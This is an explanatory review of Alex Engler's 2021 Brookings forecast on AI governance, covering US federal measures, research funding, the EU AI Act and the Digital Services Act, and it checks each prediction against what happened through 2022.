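# Alex Engler's forecast of six developments in AI governance, and what came of them in 2021, 2022 and after

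## The January 2021 article and its six predictions

AI governance consists of the laws, official guidance and public offices through which governments steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. In January 2021 the Brookings Institution, a policy research institute in Washington, published *6 developments that will define AI governance in 2021* (2021), in which its fellow Alex Engler described how he expected AI governance to change that year. Four developments were American: federal rules for private AI, the government's own use of AI, a new White House office, and research funding. Two were European: a coming law on AI, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms. The list covers only 2021. Engler appears to have written no such list for 2022, but he gave his expectations for that year in a separate article of 1 February 2022.

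Engler had come to policy from data work. *Alex Engler*, a biography on the site of ITIF, another Washington think tank, lists jobs as a data scientist at the Urban Institute, at the research organisation MDRC and in the local government of Washington, D.C. He had also taught at the University of Chicago and designed a master's degree in data science and public policy at Georgetown University. His background shows in the article, which is most careful about how agencies count their AI spending and what data the platforms would have to open up.

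The article most likely appeared on 21 January 2021, the day after Joe Biden took office. Gibson Dunn's *Fourth Quarter and 2020 Annual Review of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Systems* (2021), a law firm's survey dated 29 January, cites Engler in its first footnote and gives the date as "Jan, 21, 2020". The year is wrong, since Engler discusses events of November and December 2020.

### The setting

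Donald Trump's administration had issued two sets of AI instructions in its last months, which Biden's administration had to carry out or drop. Both gave work to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that gives federal agencies binding instructions. On 17 November 2020, OMB issued guidance M-21-06 on when and how agencies should regulate private use of AI (the OMB regulation memo). On 3 December, Trump signed executive order 13960 on the federal government's own use of AI (the Trustworthy AI Order). A president can revoke a predecessor's orders, and OMB can withdraw its own memos, so a forecast based on these documents assumed that Biden would keep them.

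Congress also included lengthy provisions on civilian AI research and coordination in the defence act for 2021. Trump vetoed the act, partly because it left in place Section 230, the law that protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. On New Year's Day, the Senate voted to override the veto, as Vanian (2021) recounted in *3 things to watch for in A.I. in 2021*.

In the European Union, the European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts new laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, then amend the draft, which becomes law only when they agree on one text. This process is slow, and the Council published proposed changes to the first half of the AI law in November 2021 and to the second half the following February, according to a policy brief from Brookings (2022). When Engler wrote, the DSA was slightly further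 along than the AI law, because the Commission had published its draft of the DSA in December 2020 but had not yet published one for AI.

### The American items

Much of what Engler wrote about the United States restates deadlines others had set, so it helps to pick out the checkable predictions. These name an outcome, and usually a date, that can be checked against the record.

**Federal rules for private AI.** OMB's director, Russell Vought, had addressed the regulation memo to every executive agency, including the independent regulators. In *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Vought (2020) told them to avoid "a precautionary approach that holds AI systems to an impossibly high standard". Before writing a new rule, an agency had to decide that federal regulation was necessary and compare the AI system's risks with those of whatever it would replace. It also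 had to consider lighter tools, namely guidance, pilot programmes with waivers from existing rules, and voluntary standards. Vought acknowledged risks to privacy, safety and civil liberties, and included fairness among the memo's ten principles. Still, Engler seems right to describe the memo's framing as generally anti-regulatory.

What gave the memo some bite was a date. Agencies with regulatory powers had to send OMB a plan by 17 May 2021 and post it on their websites. This document, the agency AI plan, had five parts:

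- the statutes that let the agency regulate AI;
- the information it already collected on private AI;
- the AI applications within its authority;
- the existing rules that hold AI back;
- the regulatory actions it planned or was considering.

The plans did not have to list harms that existing rules fail to cover. Engler still thought they could help Biden's administration learn what support the agencies needed to regulate well. The checkable part of this prediction is that the plans would arrive by 17 May.

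Engler also wrote that major legislative changes to AI oversight seemed unlikely "in the near future", a judgement that did not rest on any deadline. He reasoned that the agencies' actions would therefore set the precedent for protecting citizens from AI. The defence act does not contradict his judgement, because its civilian AI provisions dealt with research, coordination and voluntary standards and put no general duties on companies that sell AI.

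**The government's own use of AI.** The Trustworthy AI Order (Federal Register, 2020) sets nine principles for federal AI, including that it be lawful, accurate, understandable, regularly monitored and transparent. It does not cover the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, AI research, or AI inside common products such as word processors. Every other agency that uses AI had to compile an AI use case inventory, a list of its current and planned uses, every year. If a system conflicted with the principles, the agency had 120 days after finishing its inventory to plan how to fix or retire the system.

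Engler's dates follow from deadlines set in days. OMB had 180 days from 3 December 2020, until 1 June 2021, to publish a roadmap for its more detailed guidance (Gibson Dunn put this deadline in May). The council of federal chief information officers had 60 days, until 1 February, to settle the format of the inventories. Agencies then had 180 days, until 31 July, to compile them and another 120, until 28 November, to publish them. Engler gave these last two deadlines as "around July" and "the end of November 2021 at the latest".

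The later deadlines were less firm than they look. The agencies' 180 days began only when the council finished its part, so a delay by the council would push back everything after it. Agencies had to publish only "to the extent practicable", and the order gave no one the right to sue over a missed deadline.

Engler also expected two things that no legal text guaranteed. The roadmap would probably set out when OMB would turn vague principles into usable rules, and the inventories would probably be the most extensive catalogue of federal AI so far. *Government by Algorithm*, a 2020 report written for the Administrative Conference of the United States, provides a baseline for the inventories. Engler cited its finding that 45% of the agencies it canvassed had at least explored using AI; Gibson Dunn gives its count as 157 uses at 64 agencies. Engler also expected friction between existing systems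 and the principles. The IRS used prison data in a system for detecting fraudulent returns, which might conflict with the principle on civil rights. Outside contractors had built 33% of federal AI systems with proprietary software, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that systems be understandable and transparent.

**The National AI Initiative Office.** Congress had told the White House science office to set up a body to coordinate federal AI work. The chapter of the U.S. Code on the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) requires this body to have a director and "sufficient staff", some on loan from other agencies. Its duties, none of which lets it overrule an agency, are to support two committees, act as a point of contact, reach out to the public, and help agencies get access to new techniques and good practice.

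Engler headed this item "Formation", but the office already existed. The science office had established it on 12 January, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *White House launches the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office* (2021). Wright (2021) reported in *National AI Initiative Office launched by White House* that its founding director was Lynne Parker, the government's deputy chief technology officer. That left its staffing and influence to predict. Under Trump, the chief technology officer and Parker had run AI policy. Engler thought that if Biden returned to the Obama administration's model, in which the chief technology officer covered a wider range of subjects, the new office might be left to lead on AI. It would then be well placed to share knowledge between agencies and help them apply AI in a trustworthy way. Its staffing is easier to check than its leadership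 on AI, which depends on what counts as leading.

**Research money and computers.** The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university research outside medicine, had funded seven AI research institutes in 2020 for $140 million. Engler expected eight more in 2021 for $160 million, which would bring the network to $300 million over five years. This was well under way, as NSF had called for proposals in August 2020 and the deadline had passed on 4 December. In the call, *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2020), NSF planned about eight awards and between $128 million and $160 million in funding, so Engler's figure is the top of the range. Accenture, Amazon, Google and Intel had agreed to help with the cost, according to FedScoop's *NSF’s new AI Institutes will leverage industry resources to expand network*.

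The NSF's wider budget request for 2021 included $868 million for AI, just over a tenth of the total, compared with about $500 million spent the year before. The $868 million covered every project that applied AI, in any science, as well as education and access to computing. Engler read the budget requests sceptically and thought funding for fundamental AI research might grow by tens of millions of dollars, "rather than hundreds of millions". This is one of the few places in the article where he predicts less than the headline figure suggests, though checking the prediction would require a similarly close reading of the budget.

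The last American prediction was partly out of date when Engler made it. He wrote that the Department of Energy expected to switch on its first two exascale computers, which perform a billion billion operations a second, in 2021. The defence act required the department to make its high-performance computing available for AI research. The two machines were Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and Aurora, at Argonne. Intel had disclosed in July 2020 that a chip essential to Aurora would be at least six months late. In October, an under secretary of the department confirmed in an interview for insideHPC's *DOE Under Secretary Dabbar's Exascale Update* (2020) that Frontier would come first, in 2021, and Aurora at some point after it. By 24 November, the department's *ASCR Computing Upgrades At-a-Glance* (2020) listed Frontier's installation for 2021–2022 and Aurora's for 2022–2023. In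 January 2021 it was still possible that Frontier would be switched on that year, but the department no longer planned this for Aurora.

### The European items

Engler thought events in Europe were "easily as important" as those in the United States. He predicted that the European Commission would propose an AI law, later known as the AI Act, in the first half of 2021, and that the proposal would focus on high-risk applications. He left open how the Commission would define high risk, what it would require of such systems, who would enforce the law and who would be responsible for harm.

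Both predictions were fairly likely to come true. Kroet (2020) reported in *EU tech companies to see commission's AI legal proposals by Q1 2021* that a senior Commission official had promised a proposal by the first quarter of 2021 "at the latest". Engler allowed three more months. The Commission had also laid out a risk-based approach in a white paper of February 2020.

Engler's account of what would happen afterwards was weaker. He saw a vote in the European Parliament as a sign that the law could pass. He dated the vote to September 2020, though Gibson Dunn's footnotes date the Parliament's resolution on AI ethics to 20 October. He also warned that the law "could also require unanimous approval by the heads of all EU nations", which was doubtful. In Commission slides on the proposal, Scalzo describes it as based mainly on Article 114 of the EU's treaty, which is used to make rules for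 the internal market and under which a weighted majority of national ministers is enough.

Engler's larger concern was trade. Software that screens job applicants or decides who is eligible for credit crosses borders easily, and it was likely to count as high-risk. If the EU imposed stricter limits than Congress would accept, trade could suffer and the rules could be less effective. He noted that Washington had so far offered the EU little basis for cooperation.

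The DSA was a different kind of item, because anybody could read the draft. Engler described its duties and gave no date for its passage, so the only thing to check is whether those duties survived into law. As he described them, every online platform would have to:

- give users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it removes their content, even if an automated system made the decision;
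- label each advertisement with the main parameters behind its targeting, such as the user's age or browsing history.

Platforms with more than 45 million active users in the EU would have to do more. They would keep a public database of their advertisements and the groups targeted, submit to independent audits of how they handle illegal content and manipulation, give approved academic researchers access to their data, and explain how their recommender systems work. (A recommender system is the algorithm that decides which posts or videos a user sees.)

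He did not rate these equally. He could not say what the recommender duty would achieve, since it covered the algorithm as a whole and would not explain why a particular video appeared. Access for researchers was the one he thought could be "enormously valuable", provided the data were detailed enough. With it, outsiders might measure the harms and benefits of the algorithms and challenge the companies' choices. He also pointed out that the draft did not dictate how any algorithm should work. His overall claim was that it would bring more transparency about algorithms than any other law in the world, at least for large platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Amazon. (Amazon, Facebook and Google all give Brookings general support, as a note under the article discloses.)

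### Recommendations and possibilities

Some sentences in the Brookings article look like predictions but are advice. Engler wrote that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination at work, needed new rules for AI hiring systems. He wanted the government to reverse a housing regulation that, in his view, put an "insurmountable burden of proof" on people who claim that a mortgage or rental algorithm discriminated against them. He also thought existing rules on autonomous vehicles and AI-enhanced medical devices needed adapting. He did not say any of this would happen in 2021, so it would be unfair to judge his forecast by what agencies failed to do.

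Engler was even less definite in the closing paragraphs. He wrote that Congress might restrict facial recognition, as some American cities had, or give the Federal Trade Commission more power over harmful AI. The Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly democratic governments formed in June 2020, might encourage more principled use of AI. He thought antitrust investigations of Facebook and Google, and the EU's proposed competition law, the Digital Markets Act, would likely affect algorithms indirectly. He acknowledged that none of this might happen.

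His confidence in the overall thesis also drops as the article goes on. In the title, the developments "will define" the year. In the introduction, the year "promises to be" an inflection point, and by the end 2021 "may be" a foundational year, a claim that no evidence could refute.

### Other forecasts for 2021

To judge how cautious Engler was by the standards of the time, the best comparison is *AI Policy Issues to Watch in 2021*, a ranked list of eight issues by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group. The group ranked a European law on algorithmic transparency first and expected the EU to *enact* it in 2021. Engler wrote only of proposals, one that he expected and another that he described. A transatlantic agreement on AI and a comprehensive American AI law tied for second place. The group said only that the American law "may" come, but Engler thought major legislation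 unlikely, so the two lists do differ here. The group also covered the Council of Europe, UNESCO, the courts and public protest, none of which is among Engler's six predictions.

Like Engler, Gibson Dunn's review covers the OMB regulation memo, the Trustworthy AI Order, the defence act and the coming EU law, and sees a possible "inflection point in AI governance". The firm cites him for that phrase, and a later sentence, on research funding and the new White House office, repeats his almost word for word without a footnote. Because the review draws on his article, its agreement with him is little evidence that he was right.

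Engler does not mention the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In the defence act, Congress had given NIST two years to write a framework for managing the risks of AI. The law firm Wiley, in its newsletter *Top 4 Areas to Watch in 2021 in AI Legal and Regulatory* (2020), already expected the agency to finish guidance on explainable AI during the year. Engler's six items also leave out the last theme in Vanian's forecast for *Fortune*, software that writes, such as OpenAI's GPT-3. Vanian treated it as a matter for business, and expected companies to use it on financial documents and sales calls.

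## What had come true by the end of 2021

Engler's predictions about Europe and research institutes did better in 2021 than those that depended on OMB's deadlines. Each prediction is rated right, right but late, wrong or not testable as of 31 December 2021. Some of the six items contain several predictions with different ratings.

### Federal rules for private AI

Engler wrongly expected the agencies to deliver their AI plans by 17 May 2021. The Department of Energy's web page *M-21-06* (2021), dated 15 August, states only that the department "has no information in response" to the OMB regulation memo. The department may have told OMB this by May, but the memo also required agencies to publish their plans. Most agencies published none, according to a Stanford count from December 2022.

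An empty plan did not necessarily breach Vought's instructions. He had asked agencies for statutes "specifically governing" their regulation of AI. Few such statutes existed, so an agency could truthfully answer that it had none, even if its ordinary powers covered products that use AI. But Vought had also asked what companies and other interested groups thought about regulatory barriers, and an agency could find that out only by asking them. A one-sentence reply gave Biden's administration none of the information Engler hoped it would get. The change of government probably reduced the pressure on agencies to reply fully, since the new leadership at OMB had little reason to press them for lists of rules that hold AI back.

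Under this heading, he also correctly predicted that major legislation on AI oversight was unlikely. Inside Privacy (2021), a blog by the law firm Covington, concluded in December that the United States had not adopted a broad approach like the EU's and was concentrating on investment. The post is unreliable on dates, because it treats the defence act for 2021 as still waiting for a Senate vote. Gibson Dunn's *2021 Artificial Intelligence and Automated Systems Annual Legal Review* (2022) draws the same conclusion in nearly the same words, so the two are not really independent sources.

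In June 2021, Democratic senators reintroduced a bill to stop federal agencies using facial recognition, a step that Engler had thought possible. Senator Ron Wyden proposed letting the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) make companies assess the impact of "high-risk automated decision systems", and Senator Ed Markey wanted online platforms to tell users what kinds of algorithms they use. Congress passed none of these bills in 2021. It did pass two AI bills as part of the defence act for 2022, according to Gibson Dunn, but they concerned AI in the government and the military.

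### What the agencies did without a new law

Engler had reasoned that, with Congress inactive, federal agencies would set the precedent for protecting people from AI. This is too vague to mark right or wrong, though 2021 went roughly that way. Agencies mostly explained how existing laws applied to AI or announced that they would look into it, and they wrote few binding rules.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, for which Engler had recommended new rules on hiring systems, started an AI initiative on 28 October. The EEOC (2021) planned to form an internal working group, hold listening sessions, gather information about hiring tools, identify good practice and issue technical assistance. None of these steps creates a new legal duty. The commission's chair, Charlotte Burrows, argued that "anti-discrimination laws still apply" however the technology develops. Engler had expected the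 OMB regulation memo to shape what agencies did, but the announcement contains no reference to it, and there is no sign that it affected this initiative.

On housing, the government started to do what Engler had recommended. Biden ordered a review on 26 January, as a later notice in the Federal Register recounts, and on 25 June HUD (2021), the housing department, proposed to undo its 2020 rule on discrimination and restore the one from 2013. The older rule covers practices that look neutral but have a discriminatory effect, and it divides the burden of proof into three steps:

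1. The person complaining must prove that a specific practice causes, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect.
2. The landlord or lender must then prove that the practice is necessary for a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest.
3. The person complaining can still win by proving that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same interest.

For a mortgage algorithm, the second step matters most, because the lender has to justify the model and is the one who knows how it works. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked the 2020 rule in October 2020, before it took effect, so the 2013 rule had applied all along. Engler's description was therefore somewhat misleading, because he wrote as if the 2020 rule was already placing an "insurmountable" burden on people with complaints. HUD took comments on its proposal until 24 August 2021 and did not issue the final rule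 until March 2023.

Shortly before Engler's article came out, the Food and Drug Administration published what it called its first action plan for AI-based medical software. The National Law Review's *FDA Issues Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Action Plan* dates the plan to 12 January 2021. One of its five planned actions concerns devices that use machine learning and so can change after the agency has reviewed them. The FDA proposed that a manufacturer state in advance which aspects of the software would change through learning and how it would keep those changes under control. The agency intended to publish draft guidance on this in 2021 but only did so in April 2023. It did publish a set of principles for good machine learning practice with the Canadian and British regulators on 27 October 2021. Crowell & Moring's *EEOC Joins the List of Executive Branch Agencies Launching Initiatives*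 counts this among a "flurry" of agency efforts that autumn.

In June the transport department's road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, imposed the year's most concrete new duty by ordering companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles and cars with advanced driver assistance. Inside Privacy also lists it among the year's changes. The order gave the agency data it had lacked, but set no standard for how safely an automated vehicle must drive.

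The FTC went further in its warnings than any of these agencies. In a blog post of 19 April, it told companies that selling or using racially biased algorithms could count as an unfair or deceptive practice under the FTC Act. It also mentioned the laws on credit reporting and equal access to credit. According to Gibson Dunn, the FTC expected companies to audit their training data, test for bias before and during use, and avoid exaggerating what their products could do. The post described how the FTC meant to use its existing powers, though it was not a regulation.

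The FTC's January settlement with Everalbum, whose photo app used facial recognition, had shown what such enforcement could involve. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about the feature and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The company had to delete the models and algorithms it had built with users' photos, which is a heavier penalty for an AI company than deleting the photos alone.

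Engler had also thought Congress might give the FTC more power over harmful AI. Instead, the agency lost some power in April, when the Supreme Court ruled that it could no longer use court injunctions to recover money for consumers. Senator Mike Lee introduced a bill on 15 December to restore this power, too late for Congress to act on it in 2021.

### The government's own use of AI

The Trustworthy AI Order set a series of deadlines, starting with 1 February 2021, by which the council of chief information officers was supposed to settle the format of the AI use case inventories. The council's guidance has 2021 in the title but seems to have come out only in the autumn. OMB's roadmap was due on 1 June, but OMB does not appear to have published one by the end of the year.

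Engler had expected the agencies to finish their inventories around July and publish them by the end of November, but they did neither. According to Digital Government Hub's *2024 Federal Agency Inventories of AI Use Cases*, agencies began publishing their first inventories in June 2022, about seven months later than he had forecast. *Agencies Begin to Comply with 2020 Executive Order on AI Transparency*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, also describes "some agencies" complying with parts of the order over the summer of 2022.

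Engler's prediction about the inventories came true later than he expected, and his prediction about the roadmap was wrong. The agencies were not much to blame for the delay up to December 2021, because their deadlines ran from the date of the council's guidance. If the guidance came out in the autumn, the inventories were due in the spring of 2022 and their publication in the summer.

The delay also postponed an answer to the question Engler found most interesting, whether existing federal systems conflicted with the order's principles. Without inventories, for example, the public could not tell whether the tax agency's use of prison data was a problem.

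The more usable guidance of 2021 came from outside the White House. In June the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a list of practices for the accountable use of AI, covering governance, performance, data and monitoring over time. The same month, the Senate passed a bill that would have required OMB to develop principles and policies for government AI, based partly on the Trustworthy AI Order, but the bill did not become law that year.

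### The National AI Initiative Office

The office already existed when Engler's article appeared, so its formation was a safe prediction. Lynne Parker remained its director throughout the year, which gave it some continuity between two very different administrations. Gibson Dunn reports that Parker suggested the United States needed a vision for regulating AI similar to the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, a position Trump's OMB would probably not have endorsed.

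Engler's statement about staffing cannot be tested because the law set no number for "sufficient staff". Even an exact head count would not show whether the office had enough.

Engler thought the office might lead on AI if the chief technology officer covered a wider range of subjects. Biden did not appoint a chief technology officer in 2021, which left the office more room to lead than Engler had imagined. The government set up a task force that year to plan a national research cloud, a shared supply of computing power and data for researchers who cannot afford their own. Parker co-chaired the task force, which had to report to Congress in May and November 2022.

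The science office's own leadership, however, took charge of protecting the public. In November it announced public listening sessions for a "bill of rights" for an automated society. Its director, Eric Lander, wanted the document to have "teeth", and the government could enforce it by refusing to buy systems that violated it. This was closer to what the public thinks of as AI governance than anything the new office did in its first year, and Engler had not predicted it.

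### Research money and computers

Engler was right about the new research institutes, but his numbers were too low. On 29 July 2021, the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced eleven institutes and $220 million, where he had expected eight and $160 million. NSF kept to the planned average of $20 million per institute but funded three more. With the seven from 2020, this made a network of 18 institutes and $360 million.

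Engler's prediction about NSF's other AI spending can't be tested with the headline figures, because he predicted growth only in fundamental research, which was one part of the $868 million NSF had requested. The total could rise by hundreds of millions without proving him wrong, or stay flat while fundamental research grew.

Congress was considering much larger sums. On 8 June the Senate voted 68 to 32 for the U.S. Innovation and Competition Act, which would put more than $200 billion into science and technology over five years. According to Gibson Dunn, $80 billion of that was for research into AI, robotics and biotechnology. The House had not agreed to the bill by the end of the year. Inside Privacy notes that the defence act for 2021 had already authorised $1.2 billion for AI research at the Department of Energy up to 2025, but Congress has to provide the money separately.

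The prediction about the two exascale computers was wrong. Frontier came fairly close. Oak Ridge received its cabinets in the autumn of 2021 but then needed months to get so many new processors working together reliably. Frontier reached exascale speed in a test published on 30 May 2022. On a generous reading of "switch on", Engler missed by a few months.

Aurora was years late, with more delays after the one Intel had disclosed in 2020. Argonne finished installing the hardware in June 2023, and Aurora reached exascale speed in May 2024. The delays probably had little effect on AI governance in 2021. Engler's point was that the department's supercomputers could support AI research, and the older ones were already available for that.

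### The EU's AI proposal

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, within the first half of the year, as Engler had predicted. The Commission official who had promised a proposal by the end of March was wrong by three weeks.

He was also right that the proposal would concentrate on high-risk applications, though it has more levels than he described. Meltzer and Tielemans (2022), in *The European Union AI Act*, list four:

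| Level of risk | What the Commission proposed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | A ban | Social scoring of citizens by public authorities |
| High | Checks before sale, and duties on matters such as data quality and human oversight | Software that screens job applicants |
| Limited | Duties to inform people | A chatbot, whose users must learn that they are dealing with a machine |
| Minimal | No new duties | A spam filter |

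Engler's article covers only the second row and does not mention outright bans, or disclosure duties for systems that are not high-risk. Still, most of the proposal's obligations apply to high-risk AI systems, and both of his examples, employment decisions and financial eligibility, were on the Commission's list.

The proposal answered most of the questions Engler had left open. A system could be high-risk because it was a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a car, or because it had one of the listed sensitive uses. An outside body would generally have to check the products, but for most of the listed uses the company could assess its own system, which became one of the most disputed parts of the draft. National authorities would enforce the law, and a new European Artificial Intelligence Board would coordinate them. His question about who is accountable for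 harm remained partly open, because the Commission planned to address liability in a separate proposal.

His worry about trade could not be tested in 2021 because the law was not yet in force. In its regulation memo, OMB had asked agencies to avoid unnecessary differences from the risk-based rules of trading partners, and in September the EU and the United States included AI in the work of their new Trade and Technology Council. But Meltzer and Tielemans point out that American policy compares the risks of an AI system with those of whatever it would replace, which the Commission's draft did not explicitly do. A medical system that makes fewer mistakes than doctors might therefore look better to an American regulator than to a European one.

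Engler's remark that the law might need unanimous approval by the heads of all EU nations was wrong about both the institution and the voting rule. The AI Act went to the Council of the European Union, where ministers vote. Heads of state and government meet in the European Council, which sets the EU's general direction and does not pass laws. The Act followed the ordinary legislative procedure, in which the Council of the European Union normally decides by qualified majority, meaning at least 55% of member states (15 of the 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

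The EU does require unanimity in some areas, such as taxation. Even under the ordinary procedure, ministers generally need it to amend a proposal against the Commission's wishes. But no single country could veto the AI Act, so Engler had made the law look harder to pass than it was.

The law was still some way from passing in December. In November, the Council's Slovenian presidency had proposed changes that included a definition of AI that would narrow the law to machine learning. Under that definition, the law might not cover older software that follows rules written by people, even when it made the same decisions about jobs or credit.

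### The Digital Services Act

Engler gave no date for the DSA, but it moved faster in 2021 than the AI Act. The Council agreed its position on 25 November, and Parliament's internal market committee adopted its own on 14 December. The full Parliament still had to vote, and then Parliament and the Council had to negotiate a common text.

The duties Engler had described were still in both versions. The committee wanted to extend researchers' data access to non-profit organisations, which would have strengthened the provision Engler valued most. The Council wanted the Commission to take charge of enforcement against systemic violations by the largest platforms. Engler's claim that the DSA would bring more transparency about algorithms than any other law could not be tested in 2021, because no platform had to comply with the DSA yet.

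## Engler's outlook for 2022 and what that year brought

On 1 February 2022 Engler published *The EU and U.S. are starting to align on AI regulation* at Brookings. Most of the article argues for closer cooperation between the two and gives hardly any dates, so it is harder to check than the 2021 list. It does contain five claims about where AI governance was going:

- American agencies were assembling a set of rules and inquiries that was starting to look "a bit like" the EU's list of high-risk AI.
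- The United States might end up leading in many practical areas of AI regulation.
- The AI Act might bring no significant oversight for years, even after it passed.
- The European Parliament was increasingly likely to pass the DSA.
- A US Senate bill on researchers' access to platform data suggested that the two sides could agree on online platforms too.

Engler was more cautious in the text than in the title. He thought shared ambitions did not make consistent rules especially likely, and cited a 2009 analysis that documented thousands of regulatory differences and trade barriers between the EU and the United States. Gibson Dunn had expressed a similar view twelve days earlier, when it saw "tentative signs of convergence."

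### The AI Act

Gibson Dunn and Engler disagreed about how quickly EU regulation would move. Gibson Dunn wrote in January 2022 that the EU was expected to finalise the AI Act that year. Engler gave no date for its passage but compared it with the GDPR, under which regulators had fined Amazon €746 million and WhatsApp €225 million. He wrote that most of the large fines had come two years after the GDPR took effect and four years after it passed. The Amazon and WhatsApp fines took even longer, coming in 2021, three years after the GDPR took effect in May 2018 and five years after the EU adopted it in 2016.

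Gibson Dunn's expectation was wrong. The Council of the European Union did not adopt its position on the AI Act until 6 December 2022, and it could not start negotiating with Parliament until Parliament had a position too, as Wilson Sonsini's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022) explains. Parliament was due to finish its position in March 2023, according to EUROGIP's *Council of the EU calls for safe AI* (2022). At the end of 2022, the law had no final text and no company had to obey it. This fits Engler's claim, although one year is not enough to confirm a forecast about several years.

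The law firm Wilson Sonsini considered the Council's version friendlier to business than the Commission's. The Council of the EU's press release (2022) lists the main changes. The definition of AI now covered machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", so it could still include some older rule-based software that the Slovenian presidency's narrower definition might have left out. An extra test would remove systems from the high-risk category if they were unlikely to cause serious violations of fundamental rights or other significant risks. The Council was stricter than the Commission in extending the ban on social scoring to private companies.

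The Council also added provisions on general-purpose AI, which covers systems with many possible uses, such as large language models. The Commission had sorted systems by their intended use, which works for software that only screens job applicants but not for a model that can also write poems and summarise medical notes. Under the Council's text, some of the requirements for high-risk systems would apply to general-purpose systems that could be used in a high-risk way or built into a high-risk product. The Council left the hardest part, deciding how those requirements would apply, to a later act that would follow a consultation and an impact assessment.

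OpenAI released ChatGPT six days before the Council adopted its text. The Council had already been negotiating for months, so the provisions were not a reaction to ChatGPT. In February, Engler had pointed out that teams in several countries could retrain and build on the same model, but he treated this as a complication for international trade and did not suggest that the models themselves might need rules.

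### The Digital Services Act and the American platform bill

Engler's claim about the DSA was right and rather cautious. Parliament had already adopted its negotiating position on 20 January, and the Council had adopted its own in November 2021. The two reached a political agreement on 23 April 2022, according to *Digital Services Act (Questions and Answers)*, a Commission text reposted by the Czech site Kurzy.cz. Parliament approved the final text on 5 July and the Council on 4 October. The EU published the law on 27 October, and it entered into force on 16 November, less than two years after the Commission proposed it.

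The duties that Engler described in January 2021 remained in the final law, and he listed the main ones for large platforms again in *The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation*, an April 2023 Brookings paper. These platforms must also offer users a version of the recommender system that does not rely on profiling. The final law goes slightly further than the draft by banning advertising that profiles children or uses sensitive data such as a person's religion.

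The DSA's effect on transparency could still not be tested in 2022, because the Commission designated no platforms as very large that year. The strictest duties apply only to platforms with that designation, which have four months to comply after receiving it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Entry into force of Digital Services Act containing specific compliance rules*.

Engler saw a parallel in an American bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. Under the bill, university researchers would apply to the National Science Foundation for approval to work with a platform's raw data, and a new office in the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would make the companies comply. The DSA has a similar provision on researchers. Congress did not pass the bill in 2022. In the 2023 Brookings paper, Engler was still urging the United States to create a legal framework for online platforms,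 so the gap between the United States and the EU on this subject had grown.

### What the American agencies did

Engler's evidence that American agencies were catching up came mainly from 2021 and included the FTC's warning about biased algorithms and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's AI initiative. He also cited an inquiry by five financial regulators into how banks use AI, and three appointments. The FTC had hired Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, and the White House science office had hired Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Rashida Richardson, both experts on the harms of AI. The Brookings article presents these appointments as a sign that the administration's outlook was closer to the EU's than many people realised.

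Over the following months the agencies produced several of the things he expected:

- **Credit.** In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that a lender must give specific reasons for refusing credit even if an algorithm made the decision. A lender cannot excuse itself by saying that its model is too complex to explain.
- **Hiring.** The same month, the employment commission published guidance on hiring software and disability. An employer can break the law if its software rejects a disabled applicant who could do the job with reasonable adjustments, even if another company made the software.
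- **Commercial surveillance.** In August the FTC asked for comments on possible rules about how companies collect and exploit personal data, including errors and discrimination by automated systems.
- **Risk management.** The National Institute of Standards and Technology published a first draft of its AI risk framework on 17 March and the final version in January 2023.

None of these created a new legal duty. The credit and hiring documents explain existing laws, and the risk framework is voluntary. After its notice, the FTC would still have to draft a rule, publish it for comment and defend it in court if companies sued. In February, when Engler wrote that the FTC had already started a rulemaking process, the agency had announced only that it was considering one.

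Enforcement had a more immediate effect. In March the FTC made WW, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy algorithms it had built with data improperly collected from children. The FTC had imposed the same remedy on Everalbum in 2021, so deletion seemed to be becoming a regular penalty.

The comparison with the EU's high-risk list is accurate for hiring, credit and medical devices, but not for access to education, the management of workers, and policing, which are also on the list. By October, Engler was criticising the agencies for neglecting these three areas. The AI Act would require a company to check a high-risk system before selling it, whereas most American agencies could act only when someone broke an older law that happened to apply. In 2023 Engler concluded that no American agency had the powers to enforce all the principles the White House had set out by then.

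His suggestion that the United States might lead in practice was partly right. The AI Act was unfinished, so an American lender or employer had more official guidance about AI in 2022 than the Act gave anyone in Europe. But the GDPR already limited significant decisions made without human supervision. According to the 2023 Brookings paper, Uber had to reinstate six drivers in 2021 because an algorithm alone had fired them. Engler's February article discusses the GDPR only as a guide to how slowly the AI Act might work, and omits the GDPR's existing effect on algorithms.

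The EU and the US made modest progress on cooperation. In December 2022 their Trade and Technology Council published a joint roadmap for developing shared terms and ways to measure how trustworthy AI is. Engler had recommended working towards common definitions, but he had also hoped that regulators would test AI systems together and let researchers study platform data from both continents.

### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

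The White House science office published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights on 4 October 2022, eleven months after announcing the project. It has five principles, which Common Dreams' *AI Bill of Rights* (2022) lists along with the reactions of campaigners:

1. AI systems should be safe and effective.
2. Algorithms should not discriminate.
3. People should have control over their data.
4. People should know when an automated system is in use and get an explanation of its decisions.
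5. People should be able to opt out and turn to a human being.

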